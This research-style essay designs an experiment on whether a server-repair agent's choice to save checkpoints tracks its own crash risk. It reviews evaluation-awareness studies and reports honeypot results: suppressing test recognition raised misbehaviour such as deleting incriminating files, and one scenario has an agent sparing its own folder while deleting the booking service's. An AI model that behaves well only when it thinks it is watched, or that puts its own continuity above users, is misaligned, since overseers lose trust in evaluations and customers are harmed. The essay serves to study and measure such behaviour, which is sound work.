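OpenAI's tests of destructive actions concern the user's work, so they don't measure whether an agent recognises that it depends on the machine it is changing. *SchemeArena* (2026) includes a cleanup task that would erase files the agent needs to restore itself, but the agent is told this. A test of recognition would have to let the agent discover the dependence itself. For example, the repair agent could be asked to free disk space by deleting two folders of apparently temporary files. The server's list of running programs would show that the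 agent's own session was using one folder and the booking service the other. An agent that never checked the list would delete both. If an agent checked the list and spared only its own folder, it would have recognised its own dependence on the server but ignored the customers who rely on the booking service.

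## How to design a test of whether a self-model affects behaviour

The repair agent can protect itself against a crash by saving a checkpoint, a copy of its notes and progress that a new session can continue from. Whether this is worth doing depends on how likely the agent's own session is to crash. An experimenter can therefore change that risk and see whether the agent's choice changes with it. The server figures below are all invented.

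### Choosing and measuring the fragility

The experimenter needs a measurable fragility, such as the share of sessions that crash before the repair ends. The agent must also be able to do something about that fragility, or accurate information about it would not affect the agent's behaviour.

Saving a checkpoint costs the agent 2 points, and a crash without one costs 50. The agent's instructions state both costs. If p is the chance of a crash and a checkpoint prevents the whole loss, saving one pays when

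p × 50 > 2, or p > 0.04

At a risk of 1 percent, an unprotected session loses 0.5 points on average, so the agent should skip the 2-point checkpoint. At 20 percent, it loses 10 points on average, so the agent should save one. Both risks are far enough from the break-even risk of 4 percent that a rough estimate will lead to the right choice.

The experimenter then sets up a copy of the server with a program that ends sessions at random at one of these rates, and checks that the program works. This check takes many runs, because if 2 of 200 trial sessions crash, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, and the upper end of that range is only just below the threshold.

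### Getting a forecast

Next, the experimenter asks the agent to estimate its crash risk and scores the estimates for overconfidence and AUROC, as with the coding tasks. The experimenter should put the question to a separate copy of the agent in the same situation, because asking about crashes may prompt the agent to save a checkpoint.

Barkan warns that the confidence a model states may differ from the confidence that guides its decisions. One way to estimate the latter is to raise the price of a checkpoint until the agent stops buying. If 50 points are at stake and the agent stops at 5, it is acting as though the risk were 5/50, or 10 percent. This figure reflects both the agent's estimate of the risk and its dislike of losses. To separate them, the experimenter can offer the agent insurance, at the same prices, against a gamble with known odds, such as a die roll.

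An outside predictor should attempt the same forecast from the same files. Under the definition of introspection that Song and colleagues propose, it may use no more computation than the agent does. In their temperature experiment, they gave each model its own sentences in a fresh conversation, labelled only as the work of a language model. This suggests that a fresh copy of the repair agent's model would be a good choice of predictor, because it has all the agent's general knowledge but isn't running in the session that may crash.

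The test can go ahead even if the copy forecasts as well as the agent, because a self-model doesn't require privileged access.

### Whose risk is it?

A status page lists the crash risks of two sessions, A and B. One belongs to the tested agent and the other to an unrelated agent, whose crash would not affect the tested agent. The tested agent learns which session is its own from a line in its start-up notes. The experimenter runs 200 repairs in each of three conditions.

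| Condition | Agent's own risk | Unrelated agent's risk | Checkpoint pays? | Runs with a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sessions safe | 1% | 1% | no | 60 (30%) |
| Own session fragile | 20% | 1% | yes | 140 (70%) |
| Other session fragile | 1% | 20% | no | 80 (40%) |

The self-specific difference is the agent's checkpoint rate when its own session is fragile minus its rate when the other session is fragile, or 70 − 40 = 30 points. The status page shows the same numbers in both cases, and only the line that tells the agent which session is its own changes. Comparing 70 percent with 30 would give an effect of 40 points, but some of that difference may arise because the agent saves more checkpoints whenever it reads an alarming number.

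The uncertainty of that difference comes from the two rates and the number of runs:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.047

95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about 21 to 39 points

With 50 runs per condition, the interval would run from 11 to 49 points. The other 10 points of the original 40 are the effect of a high number about somebody else. The interval for that effect runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the effect may be tiny.

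The formula assumes that the runs are independent. We would learn mostly about one repair by repeating it two hundred times, so the experimenter should use many different repairs, put each through all three conditions, and calculate the interval from the differences between repairs. Randomly swapping the letters A and B also helps, in case the agent pays more attention to whichever session comes first.

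An agent with these results uses information about itself, but not very well. When its own session is fragile, it loses an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points per run, compared with 2 if it always saved a checkpoint and 10 if it never did.

### What other results would mean

| Both safe | Own session fragile | Other session fragile | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | The agent's choice depends on its own risk |
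| 30% | 70% | 70% | It reacts to a high number, whoever it concerns |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | It has a fixed habit, or is extremely cautious |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | It underestimates its risk, or ignores it |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | It responds to its own risk by hurrying |

The forecasts help to explain a row of low rates. If copies of the agent put the fragile session's risk at 1 percent, the agent's failure to save is a reasonable response to a bad forecast. If they put it at 20 percent, the agent probably has the information and doesn't use it. A forecast of 12 percent would be wrong but still accurate enough to justify saving, because it is above 4 percent.

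An agent that skips checkpoints to finish before the crash, as in the last row, is responding poorly, but it is still using information about itself, so the result does not mean the experiment failed. Sonnet 4.5 did something similar when it rushed to close tasks near the limit of its context window.

### Giving the agent false information

A fragile session may differ from a safe one in other ways, such as a slow machine or strange error messages, and an agent could react to these without estimating its crash risk. So the experimenter repeats the test with false start-up notes that tell an agent in session B that it is in session A. The notes change the agent's self-model with one line of text, as researchers did when they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini.

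If session A is fragile and the misinformed agent saves checkpoints it doesn't need, its choice is based on the notes. The reverse swap should make an agent in the fragile session stop saving checkpoints. If the agent's choices match the machine's actual condition in both cases, it is using another source of information, which the experimenter has to identify.

### Deciding in advance what counts

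The experimenter should write down the decision rule before the first run. For example, the self-specific difference counts as established if its whole interval is above 10 points, as too small to matter if the whole interval is below 10, and as undecided otherwise. The invented result counts as established because its interval starts at 21. The 10-point threshold is a judgement about how large a difference matters. When the agent's session is fragile, each extra 10 points of checkpointing saves it 0.8 points per run.

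The rule also has to specify the number of runs, which failed runs to leave out, and what counts as a checkpoint. A copy saved after the repair shouldn't count. Without such a rule, an experimenter can try measures until one seems to show an effect. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will reach significance at the usual 5 percent level.

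### Finding the risk in the logs

An agent could pass this test just by matching a letter in its notes to a number on a page, which is a self-model only in a thin sense. In a harder version, the agent is not told the risk. The server holds records of 400 earlier sessions on each of two machines, with 80 crashes on one machine and 4 on the other. The agent has to open the records, count the crashes, work out which machine it is on and apply that machine's crash rate to itself.

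If the self-specific difference falls from 30 points to 5, the experimenter can supply the missing pieces one at a time. If the difference returns to 28 points when the notes give the number of crashes, the agent can act on the risk but doesn't work it out for itself. An operator could fix that with a short program.

Crashes can also depend on how the agent works. Suppose sessions crash only if they load more than five log files at once. The machine's overall crash record is then a poor guide to a particular agent's risk, because an agent that reads files one at a time never crashes, however often others do. To predict its own crashes, the agent would have to predict its own habits. A model that did this better than an equally capable outsider with the same records would have much more of a self-model than one that had only read a status page.

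### A safe session and no backup

The other harder version tests whether the agent distinguishes its own fragility from the database's. The agent's session has a 1 percent risk of crashing, but the database it is about to convert has no backup, and the conversion has a 5 percent chance of ruining the data. The agent loses 1,000 points if the bookings are lost, so the expected loss without a backup is 50 points. With a backup, it loses 10 points for restoring the data, so the expected loss is 0.5 points. Making a new backup deducts 2 points, the same as saving a checkpoint.

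| Agent's session | Database | Save a checkpoint? | Make a backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Copy exists | no | no |
| Fragile | Copy exists | yes | no |
| Safe | No copy | no | yes |
| Fragile | No copy | yes | yes |

A checkpoint saves the agent's notes but not the bookings, so an agent that saves one because the database has no copy has noticed a danger but chosen the wrong protection. An agent that saves a checkpoint and backs up the database whenever anything looks risky is responding to danger in general. If an agent saves checkpoints at the right times but never makes a backup, it models its own fragility but neglects that of the customers' bookings. The experimenter has to make sure that a crash can't damage the database. Otherwise, a fragile session would also be a reason to make a backup.

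### Recited advice

Models are trained on many manuals that advise saving work. That advice alone could explain why the agent saves a checkpoint in 30 percent of runs when both sessions are safe, but it can't explain the difference of 30 points, because it applies equally whichever session is fragile.

The experimenter can further reduce the role of memory by inventing a fault that no manual describes, such as a server that ends any session whose ticket number is divisible by 37. In a 2025 experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues took a similar precaution. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features in a classification problem, then asked the models to report the weights. The models did so accurately, and they could not have learned the numbers in advance from any training text. But the reports might have come from something stored during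 fine-tuning rather than from monitoring the decision as it happened. For the repair agent, a fault that changes at random from run to run would also rule out stored knowledge.

### Cues in the wording

A word like "crash" might affect an agent's behaviour beyond the fact it conveys, just as models asked for a "crazy" sentence reported a high sampling temperature whatever the real setting was. The condition with the fragile neighbour controls for most of this effect, because the agent reads the same words and numbers whether it or its neighbour is fragile. The odd prompts about sushi served the same purpose by distinguishing an altered activation from anything that was just unusual.

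The wording of the test can still cue the agent. A question such as "Would you like to save a checkpoint?" suggests the answer, so the checkpoint should be one command among many, and the agent should have to think of using it. Testing several versions of the status page, written by different people, would show whether the result depends on particular wording.

### General caution

An agent that dislikes losses may save checkpoints in a safe session even if it judges the risk correctly. If the risk of losing 50 points is 1 percent, giving up 2 points for a checkpoint is worthwhile to an agent that treats that loss as more than 200 points. Models were averse to losses in Barkan's contract experiment, so such choices are plausible.

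Caution that is the same in every condition cancels out of the self-specific difference. But an agent so cautious that it always saves will show no difference, even if its self-model is accurate. Deducting more points for each checkpoint can reveal such a self-model. With a deduction of 8 points, saving is still worthwhile when the risk is 20 percent, but when the risk is 1 percent, the deduction is sixteen times the expected loss. With a deduction of 15 points, saving isn't worthwhile at either risk, so an agent that keeps saving is doing so out of habit.

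The experimenter should also record an unrelated kind of caution, such as how often the agent asks before sending an email. If the agent both asks more often and saves more checkpoints when its own session is fragile, the information about fragility may have made it more careful in general. The software around the model must not force checkpoints.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises the test may save more or fewer checkpoints than it otherwise would. If this moves all the rates by the same amount, the difference of 30 points stays the same. An uneven shift would change the difference, and could occur if a threat to the agent's own session looks more like a test than a threat to a stranger's session, even when the status page is the same.

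Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

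These scores depend partly on factors unrelated to testing. All the models Li and colleagues compared rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more typical of real use than those written by other models, and the author of a transcript accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. The scores also depend on how the question is worded. When asked about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified it as measuring a model, but it nearly always identified the same transcripts as tests when asked where they came from. An experimenter who wants to know whether the server looks staged should therefore ask several questions and compare the test runs with real sessions by the same model.

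Asking a model about tests also suggests to it that it may be in one, so it is hard to tell how many models would have noticed unprompted. Some do mention it without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, as cited by Li and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

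A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using activations from each model's best layer, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The prompts whose activations looked most like those of tests were hardly more likely than the others to draw a remark about being tested. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of evaluation and doesn't always put it into words.

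### What happens when models stop recognising tests

Recognising a test might not change a model's behaviour, so researchers have tried suppressing that recognition to find out. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments with honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems likely to get away with it. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that represent being tested or reading suspicious content, and subtracted them while the model worked. The table compares the results for the final version of the model with those for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

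| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4's misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on the honeypots therefore depended on recognising them as tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). But recognition doesn't explain all of the improvement over Sonnet 4, particularly on research sabotage. The 8 to 9 percent figure is also the highest from several directions, and most of the others produced between 0 and 5 percent.

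Anthropic points out that none of this requires a model to deceive anyone, since recognising a test may simply remind it of its principles. Similarly, a status page that looks staged might remind the repair agent of good practice, leading it to save a checkpoint it would have forgotten on an ordinary day.

Later models show similar effects, again mostly small. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of a test led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, the second-hand summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception and self-preservation. Anthropic also called the behavioural effects modest for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. All these results are about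 misbehaviour. Nobody seems to have measured how recognising a test affects whether an agent takes precautions for itself, so the experimenter can't assume that this effect is also small.

Some controls take less work than altering activations. One is to give the agent a working copy of the server, so that its tools return consistent results. In an Anthropic test that tempts agents into destructive actions, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts, mostly because another model was simulating the tools and its results were inconsistent. Another control is to have a separate copy of the agent's model read the transcripts afterwards and judge which look like tests. If it flags runs with a fragile session more often than runs with a fragile neighbour, the 30-point difference is in doubt.

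The experimenter can also tell half the agents that they are in a test and that the crashes will really happen. This can be true even if the bookings are fake, because the agent's session really can end. If the self-specific difference is about 30 points in both halves, uneven recognition of the test is unlikely to be the cause, because the informed agents know it is a test in every condition. This method works with any model, even if the experimenter can't access its activations.

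### Changing the agent's information from inside

An experimenter who has access to the activations can alter the agent's information about its risk without changing the text. The experimenter records the activations when the agent's own session is fragile and subtracts those recorded when the other session is fragile instead. Because the text contains the same figures in both cases, the difference should mainly represent whose risk is high. Adding this difference to the activations in a safe session should lead the agent to save more checkpoints, and subtracting it in a fragile one should lead it to save fewer.

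This adds to the evidence from the start-up notes if the edit changes the agent's checkpointing and its forecast for its own session, but little else. Suppose that subtracting the direction lowers checkpointing in the fragile session from 70 to 45 percent, while subtracting any of ten random directions of the same size leaves it between 66 and 73 percent. Suppose too that the agent's forecast for its own session falls, its forecast for the other session does not change, and it completes as many repairs as before. That would be strong evidence that the agent's choice depends on an internal representation of its own risk. If the forecast changed but checkpointing did not, the direction might affect only what the agent says about its risk. Anthropic found several directions of this kind in Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention tests less often but did not change how it behaved.

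The same fall to 45 percent would mean very little if random directions also caused it, or if the agent also failed at more repairs, because an agent that can no longer write valid commands will save fewer checkpoints. Anthropic tested ten random directions on its honeypots. They somewhat reduced mentions of a test but produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour in the main experiment was not just a reaction to any strong disturbance.

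A rise in checkpointing is more convincing than a fall, since a damaged agent is less likely to perform an extra action correctly. Damage could still cause a rise. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files, but after the edit it deleted them without discussion. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action without much thought, or may have degraded its reasoning. To check for this, the experimenter can offer the repair agent a harmless, pointless command alongside the checkpoint. If the agent starts using both, the edit has made it more active in general, and the rise in checkpointing may have nothing to do with its self-model.

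The experimenter should set the strength of the edit as carefully as in concept injection. Anthropic adjusted it by trial and error, and had to use a weaker setting for long conversations than for single prompts. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some combinations of layer and strength. The experimenter should choose the strength using a separate set of repairs, and report how many garbled runs each condition produced, because leaving out those runs can make a disruptive edit look precise.

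The behaviour also needs room to change. When Heidari and colleagues pushed models towards the representation of a test, the models mentioned tests more often. Pushing them the other way did not reliably reduce the mentions, because there were hardly any to begin with. The repair agent's rates of 30 and 70 percent leave room in both directions, which is another reason to set the price of a checkpoint so that the agent sometimes buys one and sometimes doesn't.
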